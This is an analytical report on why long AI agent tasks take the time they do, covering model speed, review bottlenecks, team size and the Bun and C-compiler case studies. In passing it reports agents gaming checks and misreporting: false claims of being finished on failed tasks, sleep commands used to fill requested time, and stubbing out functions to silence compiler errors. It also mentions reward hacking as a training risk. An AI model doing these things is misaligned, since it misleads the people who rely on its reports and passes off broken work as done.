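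Runtime is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step, and models differ greatly in both. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, at 141 seconds per step, while MiniMax M3 needed 218 steps at 23 seconds each. That works out to roughly 136 minutes for hy4 and 84 for M3. M3 was therefore only about 1.6 times as fast overall, even though its steps were six times as fast. The two models solved different sets of tasks, so this comparison is inexact.

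GPT-6 Astra, the most successful model, had a median solve time of 24 minutes. On the 30 tasks in which agents had to reconstruct a program from examples of its behaviour, Astra needed 37 steps and 26 minutes, and GPT-5.6 Sol needed 67 steps and 36 minutes. Astra's average step took longer (about 42 seconds, compared with 32 for Sol), but in the first 40 steps of long runs, 28 per cent of its commands repeated an earlier one, compared with half of Sol's.

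Astra still failed on 40 of the 77 tasks. If it ran for the full three hours on each failure and for about 24 minutes, its median solve time, on each success, it used around 3.6 hours of runtime per solved task, or nine times that median. An operator could save most of this time by recognising hopeless runs early and stopping them. For Astra, elapsed time is a useful sign, since 34 of its 36 timed solutions came within the first hour. But stopping at one hour would have cut off most of hy4's solutions, which took a median of 121 minutes.

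### What faster tokens would change

Agents in this test spent between 48 and 76 per cent of each run waiting for the model, depending on which model they used. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast model would make the runs only 1.9 to 4.2 times as fast, and a model 14 times as fast would make them 1.8 to 3.4 times as fast. These estimates assume that the agents would take the same steps. With a faster model, an operator could allow more reasoning in the same time, which might reduce the number of steps.

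GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, which OpenAI advertises as up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, offers a partial check. In a trial, it finished office tasks from GDPval 5.6 times as fast as the standard service, and Er reports no loss of quality. The figure comes from a vendor, Cerebras, which ran the test on 31 July 2026 using both versions in OpenAI's coding agent Codex at medium reasoning effort. Er doesn't give the number of tasks or the token speed that Ultrafast reached.

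A gain of 5.6 times would require the standard version to have spent at least 82 per cent of its runtime waiting for the model, or 88 per cent if Ultrafast was 14 times as fast. Both shares are above the range in the terminal test, which is plausible because writing a report or filling in a spreadsheet involves less computation outside the model than repairing scientific software. The result is consistent with Amdahl's law but can't confirm it, since Er doesn't report how much of the standard runs' time was spent waiting for the model.

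Ultrafast's 5.6-fold speed-up also applies only to the agent's runtime. If the agent takes about four minutes on a GDPval task, as the claimed hundredfold speed-up suggests, Ultrafast saves about three and a half minutes. That is small compared with the 109 minutes an expert spends reviewing the output.

Faster runs matter more when someone needs the result before deciding what to do next. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode*, OpenAI says its research teams could complete several rounds of work in a day instead of starting experiments overnight and checking the results in the morning. A ten-hour run allows one round a day. At 5.6 times the speed, it would take about 1.8 hours, leaving time for four rounds in an eight-hour day. This assumes the model accounts for all ten hours. If the experiment itself takes eight of them, a faster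 model can't bring the run below eight hours.

### What agents do with more time

In 2024, AI agents gained less from extra time than human experts did. METR's RE-Bench tested both on the same open-ended machine-learning research tasks. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts.

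Later evidence is more favourable to agents. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models with human experts on experimental research, finds no clear evidence that experts would overtake the models if both had a larger computing budget. The comparison uses the experts' best attempt at each task and the models' median over six runs, which favours the experts. But the experts' scores varied widely, and the budget is measured in GPU hours, so *TasteVal* doesn't directly show what either side would do with another day of work.

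In the terminal test, the average score out of 1 rose from 0.29 after 30 minutes to 0.43 at the end of the run. The gains depended on the model. On the tasks outside the reconstruction set, Astra and Sol both averaged 0.53 after an hour, and two more hours raised Astra's score to 0.56 and Sol's to 0.58. The third hour produced only 21 per cent of the solutions but accounted for 51 per cent of the estimated spending, because agents resend their growing history at every step.

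An agent can benefit from a longer budget only if it keeps working. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested time by adding an instruction to 222 tasks from 18 existing tests. The instruction told the agent to work for a "full" period, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent tried every task three times with different requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest.

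| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in runtime for a request 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It overran 79 per cent of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89 per cent of the longest. It adjusted its runtime to the requested time much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. The difference between Fable and Astra persisted when the researchers swapped the software surrounding the models, so it comes mainly from the models.

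Astra kept to the requested time, but it often had nothing left to do. Among 158 of its runs with usable records, it rechecked earlier work in 74, and in 14 it appeared to finish and then ran a sleep command. All three agents scored higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest on only 23 to 25 per cent of tasks. Scores stayed the same on nearly two thirds of tasks and fell on about one in eight, so some of the improvements were probably luck too. Extra time clearly helped in some cases. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

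Many of these tasks are short and have a fixed answer that more time can't improve. The results are therefore weak evidence about month-long projects, but they show that an agent's runtime is a poor measure of how much work it has done. Agents also plan their time poorly. When no duration was requested, their median runtimes were 6 to 13 minutes, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, usually because they overestimated.

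### Waiting for tools, experiments and services

If agents spend 48 to 76 per cent of a run waiting for the model, they spend most of the rest running commands. Li and colleagues don't divide this time further, but judging by the tasks, it probably includes rebuilding and testing programs. For example, an agent trying to speed up a database has to rebuild the program and measure its speed after each change. If it makes 40 changes and each takes three minutes to build and test, that adds two hours to the run, however fast the model is.

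Better tools can reduce this wait. A build system can recompile only the parts that changed, and many computers can run the tests in parallel, so testing takes only as long as the slowest test. The agent could also make several changes before testing them together. This saves time if all the changes are good, but if one is wrong, the agent has to find out which, and it may already have built further work on the mistake.

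Experiments, such as simulations and training runs, are harder to shorten. An agent that must wait eight hours for each result before choosing the next experiment can complete at most three rounds a day. Reducing its thinking time from an hour to a minute would shorten each round from nine hours to just over eight. The agent would gain more from choosing better experiments, or from noticing after half an hour that a run has gone wrong.

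Outside services and people add waits that neither the agent nor its operator controls. A website may limit requests per minute, or a colleague may not answer until the next day. Agents can also wait for something that will never happen. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in a simulated software company in which the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It sent the question to somebody else, then spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for Alex's reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with none of the work done.

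### Waiting for human review

An agent's claim that it has finished is unreliable. In the terminal test, 92 per cent of such claims came from runs that never passed. Astra claimed to have finished an average of 24 times on each task it failed. The scoring software could reject these claims automatically, but a person who spent ten minutes checking each one would need four hours per failed task.

Reviewers at software companies already have trouble keeping up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

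The company roughly reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, though in the researchers' main estimate, developers' use of AI accounts for only a 1.46-fold increase. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

Doubling the number of requests a reviewer receives can much more than double the time until each is finished. In the simplest model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying times to review, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured in requests per day. If a reviewer can handle ten requests a day and 4.5 arrive, the average is 0.18 of a working day. If nine arrive, it is a full day, more than five times as long.

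The company coped partly through more human review, but mostly by moving review to automated tools. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment from 39 to 21 per cent. People still reviewed more requests than before, because the total number of requests had tripled. After the first human review, requests written by AI took about 20 per cent longer to merge than other requests of similar size by the same developer.

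He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written requests needed more follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these figures would miss defects that take months to appear. The study measured how many changes the company completed per month, not how long each project took. A project may finish hardly any sooner if each change has to wait for the one before it.

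Checking less is sometimes the right choice. Lijo models this for a worker who receives drafts from an AI system. Let d be the share of drafts with a serious defect, k the average time it takes to find a defect, and s the time saved later by finding it now. After V minutes of checking, the chance that a defect exists and remains hidden is d × exp(−V/k). The next minute finds it with a probability of about 1/k times that, so checking is worthwhile until the expected saving per minute falls to one minute:

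(d × s/k) × exp(−V/k) = 1, which gives V = k × ln(d × s/k)

In Lijo's example, k is five minutes and s is 590. The worker should check for about 19 minutes if 40 per cent of drafts are defective, 12 minutes if 10 per cent are, and less than a minute if 1 per cent are. Below 0.85 per cent, checking takes more time than it saves. Each tenfold reduction in the defect rate shortens checking by 11.5 minutes, as long as some checking remains worthwhile. Generating the drafts faster doesn't shorten the checking.

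The worker also has to know the defect rate. Lijo gave an AI reviewer of short financial briefs a defect rate ten times too low. It checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did with the correct rate, and let an error through in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently. Someone measuring only time would have recorded the careless reviews as an improvement in speed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the defect rate is below 0.85 per cent, somebody would first have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects.

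## Dividing one task among many agents

An operator can run several agents to try to finish a long task sooner than one agent could. Each agent can take a different part of the task, or every agent can attempt the whole task and the operator keeps the best result. Agents can also start on later steps before anyone knows which of those steps the task will need.

Dividing the parts among agents brings the time down towards the span but never below it. Having several agents each attempt the whole task doesn't shorten the chain of steps, but it saves the time that failed attempts would otherwise add. For example, if each attempt succeeds a quarter of the time and failures are independent, ten agents that start together have a 94 per cent chance of at least one success in the first round. Only starting later steps early can shorten the span itself, because steps that would have run one after another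 then overlap.

### What each extra agent costs

Brent's upper limit on completion time assumes that coordination is free. A simple way to drop this assumption is to charge a fixed amount of time, c, for every agent on the team. With p agents:

T(p) = span + (work − span)/p + c × p

Suppose that, in the 1,000-hour job with a span of 50 hours, each agent adds 0.1 hours, or six minutes, to the team's time.

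| Agents | Divisible work (hours) | Coordination (hours) | Total, including the span (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 1 | 146 |
| 50 | 19 | 5 | 74 |
| 97 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 69.5 |
| 200 | 4.8 | 20 | 74.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 151 |

The total time is lowest when one more agent would add as much time as it saves. This happens when p is the square root of (work − span)/c, which is about 97 here. A thousand agents would take longer than ten. The total changes little near this minimum, so an operator could use half as many agents and wait only four or five hours longer.

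An overhead of six minutes per agent would fit a coordinator that briefs the agents one at a time. It would also fit a team in which every pair of agents confers for six minutes, if the conversations can run in parallel, because each agent has p − 1 of them. If the whole team has to wait during each conversation, the overhead grows with the number of pairs, p(p − 1)/2, and the fastest team has only about 21 agents and takes 116 hours.

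Fred Brooks saw this kind of overhead when he managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. He added programmers after the project fell behind schedule and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he also called this an outrageous oversimplification. Newcomers have to learn what the team has already done, and the people who teach them stop working on the project while they do so. A larger team also has more pairs of people who may need to talk.

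Agents can avoid much of the training, because an operator can copy a working agent along with everything it has read. The copy still has to coordinate with the other agents and process that history at every step, which uses tokens.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's effect in teams of one to 32 agents that built web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents on seven of the eight tasks, and with six on the other. Wu and colleagues treat this as the efficient team size, but the total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size. Tokens per agent also don't measure how long the application took to build.

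### Starting before the choice is known

If each step offers ten options, covering every possibility for the next three steps takes 1,000 runs, 999 of which are wasted. Guessing which option the agent will choose takes much less compute.

*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea behind speculative decoding to an agent's actions. While a slow model or tool was still working, a fast model guessed the result, and the software started the next step from that guess. In chess, for example, a player can analyse replies to the opponent's most likely moves while the opponent is still thinking. Across chess, conversations with online shoppers and web searches, the fast model guessed the next action correctly in up to 55 per cent of cases, and runs took up to 20 per cent less time.

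Ye and colleagues say this method can save at most 50 per cent of the time. It guesses only one step ahead, so at best the steps run in pairs. If all steps take equally long and the guesses are right 55 per cent of the time, the saving can't exceed 35 per cent (0.55/1.55), even if guessing takes no time.

The accuracy of the guesses limits how much looking further ahead can help. By the same arithmetic as for drafted tokens, software that follows its best guesses, however far ahead they go, completes an average of 2.2 steps per wait at 55 per cent accuracy and ten at 90 per cent, so better guesses matter more here than more agents.

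Guessing ahead is safe only when the agent can undo a wrong step. An agent may look up whether a customer is entitled to a refund, but it shouldn't send the money on a guess. *AOSpec* (2026) extends the method to tools with side effects by running them in sandboxes, which can reverse changes to files and processes. Actions the sandbox can't isolate still have to wait.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

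Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them.
- In centralised teams, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results.
- In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other over several rounds.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and could also send each other messages.

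Kim and colleagues ran these five systems on six benchmarks with up to nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 260 combinations. All the systems had the same tools and instructions and roughly the same total budget, so each member of a team could do less than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates. Three of the figures for independent agents are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

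| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

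In financial analysis, the centralised team's success rate was 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent's. One agent could study news about regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and none needed the others' results before the end.

In PlanCraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Making an item takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, move the materials into place, and craft. The centralised team assigned the recipe lookup and the inventory check to separate agents, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents took up budget that a single agent would have used for the task.

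Kim and colleagues also propose, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule fitted 94 per cent of 16 combinations of models and benchmarks. But it can't fully explain when extra agents help. Single agents did about equally well on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, yet a coordinator improved results a great deal on one and made them worse on the other.

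The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. The only effect that passes both of the paper's robustness checks is that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents do well. The effect that matches the rule, that extra agents help less when a single agent's success rate is high, is at most suggestive after correction for the number of effects tested. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench come from 20 tasks each and are typically uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. The contrast between financial analysis and PlanCraft is much larger than that, and those benchmarks used 50 and 100 tasks.

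These models are now about a year old, and newer work suggests that stronger models benefit less from working in teams. In tests on business software, *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent planned and the other carried out the plan. The pair did slightly better when the model was weak. With stronger models the single agent did about as well, and it cost less throughout.

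### Teams that can spend more

Equal budgets allow a fair test of quality, but someone in a hurry may be willing to pay for more tokens. *RoboTeam* (Fan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of using more tokens. Its agents ran on gpt-6.1-sol and controlled four to 16 simulated robot arms using only camera images and the state of the arms. The 36 tasks included passing long timbers from arm to arm and building pictures from hundreds of cubes. The simulation kept running while the agents thought.

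In one version, a single agent controlled all the arms. Two others had one worker per arm, one with a coordinator and one without. In the fourth, an agent copied itself, including its history, whenever it saw work to share, and each copy ended when its job was done. All four versions completed 27 to 29 of the tasks, but within six hours the single agent had completed 14, while the three multi-agent versions had each completed 22 or 23.

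The teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast as the single agent in the median case, counting only tasks that both completed. With the largest sets of arms, a coordinated team of up to 16 workers took 5.5 hours on the median task and the single agent took 22, so the team was about four times as fast. The true difference may be larger, because runs stopped at 24 hours.

The two teams with one worker per arm used 1.7 and 1.9 times as many tokens as the self-copying agent, but were only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Some of the extra tokens went to communication. The teams exchanged more than 400 messages in the median task, compared with 184 for the self-copying agent, which created copies only when there was work for them.

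Robot arms are a favourable case for dividing work because each arm is an obvious unit to assign to an agent and would otherwise stand idle. A program or a proof isn't already divided into parts like this. Fan and colleagues also ran most tasks only once per version, and found that repeating a set of 12 could change the number completed by one or two. That variation is too small to explain the difference in speed.

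Running more agents at once doesn't always save time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well models direct teams of agents, Kimi K2.5 did the most work in parallel but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Avoiding duplicate work and needless waiting mattered more. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the developer of Kimi K2.5 rewarded the model early in training for finishing faster than it would by doing the parts in sequence. The developer then phased out this reward so that the model wouldn't learn to start unnecessary agents to earn it.

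### Handing a chain from one agent to the next

An operator can also divide a chain of dependent steps among agents that work one after another. This saves no time directly, since each agent waits for the one before, but it can make the chain more reliable and so reduce retries. The million-step puzzle described earlier was divided this way, with a new call for every move.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model the trade-off between a single agent, which makes more errors as its history grows, and a series of fresh agents, which loses some information at each handover. In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. They assume that its error rate rises from about 1 per cent on the first transaction to 19 per cent on the hundredth, and that each handover fails about 2 per cent of the time.

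Under those assumptions, one agent completes 20 transactions without an error 57 per cent of the time, and four agents that take five transactions each do so 71 per cent of the time. For 100 transactions, the chance is about one in 50,000 for one agent and 16 per cent for 20 agents working in series.

Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss on a real ledger task and predicted that five-step agents would start to do better at about ten transactions. They did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. The experiment used one model and one task, and didn't include chains short enough to test the crossover. Still, it explains why published results on teams disagree. The argument that a single agent is always at least as good holds if a long history does no harm, but a long history makes many models perform worse.

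### Many attempts or one longer one

An operator can have one agent reason ten times as long instead of running ten separate attempts. Both options use about the same number of tokens, but the single agent takes much longer than ten attempts run in parallel. At 50 tokens per second, ten parallel attempts of 10,000 tokens each take 200 seconds, while one chain of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 minutes.

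A model is often more accurate when it builds on its earlier attempts than when it makes separate ones. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared the two methods on three reasoning benchmarks, using five open models and equal numbers of tokens. Building on earlier attempts beat a majority vote among separate ones in 95.6 per cent of the configurations tested. *UniT* (2026) found something similar for a model that generates images, where four rounds of improvement did about as well as choosing the best of ten separate images. It still recommends separate attempts when speed matters most.

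Separate attempts work well on problems the model already solves some of the time. If it succeeds on 20 per cent of attempts, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one success. If it succeeds on one in 1,000, ten attempts have only a 1 per cent chance, and it takes 693 to reach 50 per cent. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that this is why the gains level off once the easier problems are solved, and that further progress requires more work on each answer.

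Making many attempts also requires a way to recognise the right answer among them. Majority voting, the method Sharma and Chopra compared against, fails when the right answer is rare. A proof checker or a good set of tests can pick out a single success among hundreds of failures, so Sharma and Chopra's result may not apply to formal proofs or well-tested programs.

Longer reasoning has limits too. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that longer chains often make answers less accurate. In Anchan and Sen's model, longer reasoning and separate attempts each have a minimum error rate that more compute cannot reduce. For separate attempts, this minimum depends on how often they all fail together. If a single attempt fails 20 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent of those failures affect every attempt, enough attempts bring the error rate close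 to 6 per cent. Separate attempts eventually do better than longer reasoning if its minimum error rate is 10 per cent, but never if it is 3 per cent.

Letting the agents discuss their answers seems to add little. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, found that across nine studies, systems of communicating agents scored on average 4.2 percentage points lower than separate samples or other baselines with a matched budget. In one of the studies, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, which beat a single answer (67.0 per cent) but not a plain vote on the debaters' first answers (74.7 per cent).

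Debate also uses many tokens, because every agent reads what all the others wrote. If a prompt is a quarter as long as an answer, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as 26 separate answers.

When all the agents start from the same prompt, none has evidence that the others lack. Discussion can add information only if they have seen different things, like the agents that read news and filings in the financial tasks. Even then, they have to communicate what they saw successfully. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a puzzle among several agents, their debates scored below random guessing among the four choices.

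### What helps agents divide work, and what gets in the way

Andrew Ng notes in *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster* that managers find it hard to divide a complex application among many engineers, and that the same difficulty arises with agents. He still expects that very large numbers of agents will be able to work together productively. So far this is an opinion, and much of the recent research on coding agents is about how they interfere with each other's work.

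The simplest collision is two agents editing the same text. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with scripted scenarios in which two to 32 agents rewrote one file at the same time. With n agents, n − 1 conflicts occurred. A tool that warned agents about conflicts made no difference, because the warning came after the edit. A planner that scheduled the edits beforehand removed all the conflicts. But if the planner makes the agents take turns, their edits become part of the span, and extra agents no longer save time on that file.

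Giving each agent its own files isn't enough to prevent conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 715 pairs of agents' pull requests. In 47.3 per cent of the textual conflicts, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. One possible cause is that their branches had started from different versions of the project.

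Changes can also merge without conflict but fail together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) examines this problem. For example, one agent might change a function to return metres instead of feet while another writes code that still expects feet. Each agent's tests pass on its own copy of the program, but a test of the combined program would catch the fault. Frequent merging and testing therefore limits how much work the agents build on outdated information.

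Agreeing on such a function before the work starts would prevent the problem entirely, as long as nobody changes it later. Agents don't reliably do this unless told to. In early versions of *CooperBench* (2026), which has coding agents work on separate branches of one project, many didn't coordinate until they had already started writing. Clearer instructions moved most of the coordination to the planning stage. Requiring agents to give exact line numbers for their planned edits also significantly reduced conflicts.

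Two agents may pick the same task, or one may repair a fault that another has already repaired, so agents need a shared record of who is doing what. *Before the Pull Request* (2026) describes a tool that stores agents' claims on tasks alongside the project's code. The record also lets researchers study collisions that don't appear in the finished pull requests.

Shared errors are harder to prevent, because copies of one model tend to misunderstand the same things. Mixing different models did little to help in 13 mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tried on web research. With a coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. In debates they scored two points higher, largely because of their stronger members. An automatic test can catch an error that all the agents share, unless they wrote the test from the same misunderstanding.

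## Large programs, proofs and papers that AI has produced

In 2026, AI agents wrote programs of up to a million lines, and an OpenAI model produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, Sumner's program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote from scratch a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor, a company that sells coding tools.

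All these accounts come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Sumner and Carlini work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude models did the work on both projects.

| | Bun port | C compiler | Web browser | OpenAI manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | July 2026 | February 2026 | January 2026 | October 2026 |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig translated; about a million lines added | 100,000 lines of Rust | over a million lines | 722 manuscripts in 372 families |
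| Time | 11 days | two weeks | close to a week | not disclosed |
| Agents | about 64 at peak | 16 | hundreds at once | nearly always one per paper, according to OpenAI |
| Cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 | not disclosed | price not disclosed; about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| Human involvement | one engineer supervising about 50 workflows | one researcher, mainly building tests and tools | designing the system of agents | choosing problems and organising the results; some editing |
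| What existed beforehand | the whole program and its tests | the C language, test suites and another compiler | web standards and their test suites | exactly stated problems and a proof checker |
| Check applied | the old tests and AI reviewers | test suites and real programs | an AI judge; test results not disclosed | a proof checker for about 42% of main results |
| Known defects | 19 regressions, since fixed | slow output; relies on another compiler for one part of Linux | garbled and badly styled pages | three manuscripts withdrawn, 14 revised |

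### Translating Bun

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript, so they can test a version of Bun written in any language. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, considers this crucial to the port, because the tests could serve as a definition of correct behaviour. The tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks on Linux.

The old program also had a settled structure, which Sumner told the agents to keep. Each of its 1,448 Zig files became a Rust file. An agent could translate one file without waiting for the others, because the old version already showed what each file had to provide to the rest.

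Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Agents then compiled a guide to how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. He tried the process on three files, with one agent translating each file, two others looking for mistakes, and a fourth applying the corrections.

The first attempt at the full translation went wrong after about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the project and were undoing each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands that caused this and split the agents across four copies, with 16 in each.

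The agents wrote most of the code quickly. Sumner's log of changes records more than 750,000 new lines between 7 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 4 May, though none of them worked yet. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the whole writing stage at about two days. Even by that longer estimate, the project would still have taken about nine days instead of 11 if the agents had written the code instantly.

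Next, the agents had to get the program to compile. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents worked through in roughly 12 hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. They could do most of this work in parallel by fixing errors in different files. At one point, they were clearing errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, but this stopped within a few hours after Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

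Passing the tests took about half of the 11 days. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Every test passed on Linux a day and a half later. With only 23 failing files, most of the 64 agents have nothing to repair, and each repair can uncover or cause another failure. On 14 May, after Bun had run 135 builds with tests, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

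The token counts also suggest that the agents spent much of their time waiting. They wrote 690 million tokens over the 11 days, an average of about 730 a second. About 11 agents writing without a pause would produce that many at 68 tokens a second, the speed inferred earlier for Claude Fable 5. The true speed may have been different because Sumner used a pre-release version of that model, and not all stages used 64 agents. But compiling, testing and reading files must also have taken much of the time. One slow search command could block the machine's disks for minutes.

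At ten tokens a line, the million lines in the merged change contain about ten million tokens. The agents therefore wrote nearly 70 tokens, including reviews and corrections, for each token in the merged change. The earlier estimate of how long a large program takes to write used a ratio of ten, which looks low for a project with this much checking.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. If so, the port was about 33 times as fast in calendar time. But nobody timed such a team, and the 11 days only cover the work up to when he merged the new code. Willison notes that the first stable version, Bun 1.4, came out 14 weeks later, on 20 August. The team also added many features and ran 11 rounds of security review before the release, so the port can't account for the whole delay.

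### Did the tests show that the port was correct?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the test suite to find faults in a million lines of new code when it missed so many in the old code. Kelley created Zig and is openly hostile to Sumner, but this objection doesn't depend on his motives. The tests show only that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations they cover.

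One of the 19 known regressions came from a mistranslated check. The Zig version called a function and checked its result with a command that runs in every build. The agents translated this into a similar-looking Rust command that the compiler leaves out of the version users receive. The function therefore never ran for users, and a feature that updates web pages during development broke in some cases. Developers testing the debugging version would have seen nothing wrong.

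Rust's compiler rejects many common memory errors that Zig's doesn't. But it can't fully check code that programmers mark as unsafe, and Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 such blocks a week after the merge. Sumner says that about 4 per cent of the code was in unsafe blocks by July, and he expects the share to fall. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a forum discussion of Kelley's essay, one participant argues that the $165,000 therefore didn't pay for a finished rewrite. The participant says a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the normal style of Rust, which Bun's team still has to do.

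There is also good evidence that the port works. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code, its coding agent, since June, and Willison found the Rust version in his own copy. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs, reports that the old version leaked memory and couldn't restore its database connections after a pause, and that the new one handled both perfectly. Sumner's claim about speed is therefore credible for a working translation, though the tests alone would not have established it.

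### How a second compiler divided the work

Carlini ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in loops, with no copy directing the others. Each copy claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it and started again with a fresh context.

The work was easy to divide at first, because a C compiler has to handle many separate features, such as loops and function calls, and its test suites test them separately. Each agent picked a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent tried to get a different small program to compile.

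This stopped working when they reached the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's many source files make up a single program, and all the agents ran into the same fault. Each fixed it, and they overwrote each other's changes. An agent couldn't see the next fault until the current one was fixed, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that compiles the kernel correctly. His new test compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the agent could move some of those files to GCC and try again. If one file out of 1,024 is causing the failure, moving half of the suspect files to GCC each time finds it in ten rounds. Other agents could search other files in the same way, since GCC compiled the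 files that would otherwise have stopped them.

For example, suppose the kernel exposes 160 faults that each take an hour to repair. If every fault hides the next, the repairs take 160 hours, however many agents there are. If the agents can find the faults independently, 16 of them can repair ten each in ten hours, plus search time. The span falls from 160 hours to little more than the longest single repair, even though no agent works any faster.

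The method didn't remove every dependency. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them required a further search. The method also needs a correct substitute for every unfinished part, so someone building a new kind of program, with no equivalent of GCC, would have to write the substitutes first.

The agents' writing speed doesn't seem to have been the main limit here either. They wrote 140 million tokens in two weeks, which is about 116 a second, or seven per agent. Two or three agents writing continuously at 50 tokens a second could have produced as much. Carlini found that agents would spend hours running tests if he let them, so he added an option to run only a random 1 or 10 per cent of them.

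He also built most of the agents' environment, including the tests, the scripts for compiling other programs and the format of error messages. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes. The $20,000 covers the model's tokens but not his time.

The finished compiler can build Linux for three families of processors, as well as several large programs, but it isn't a full replacement for GCC. Its assembler and linker, which handle the last stages of turning code into a program, still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. Even with every optimisation turned on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with none.

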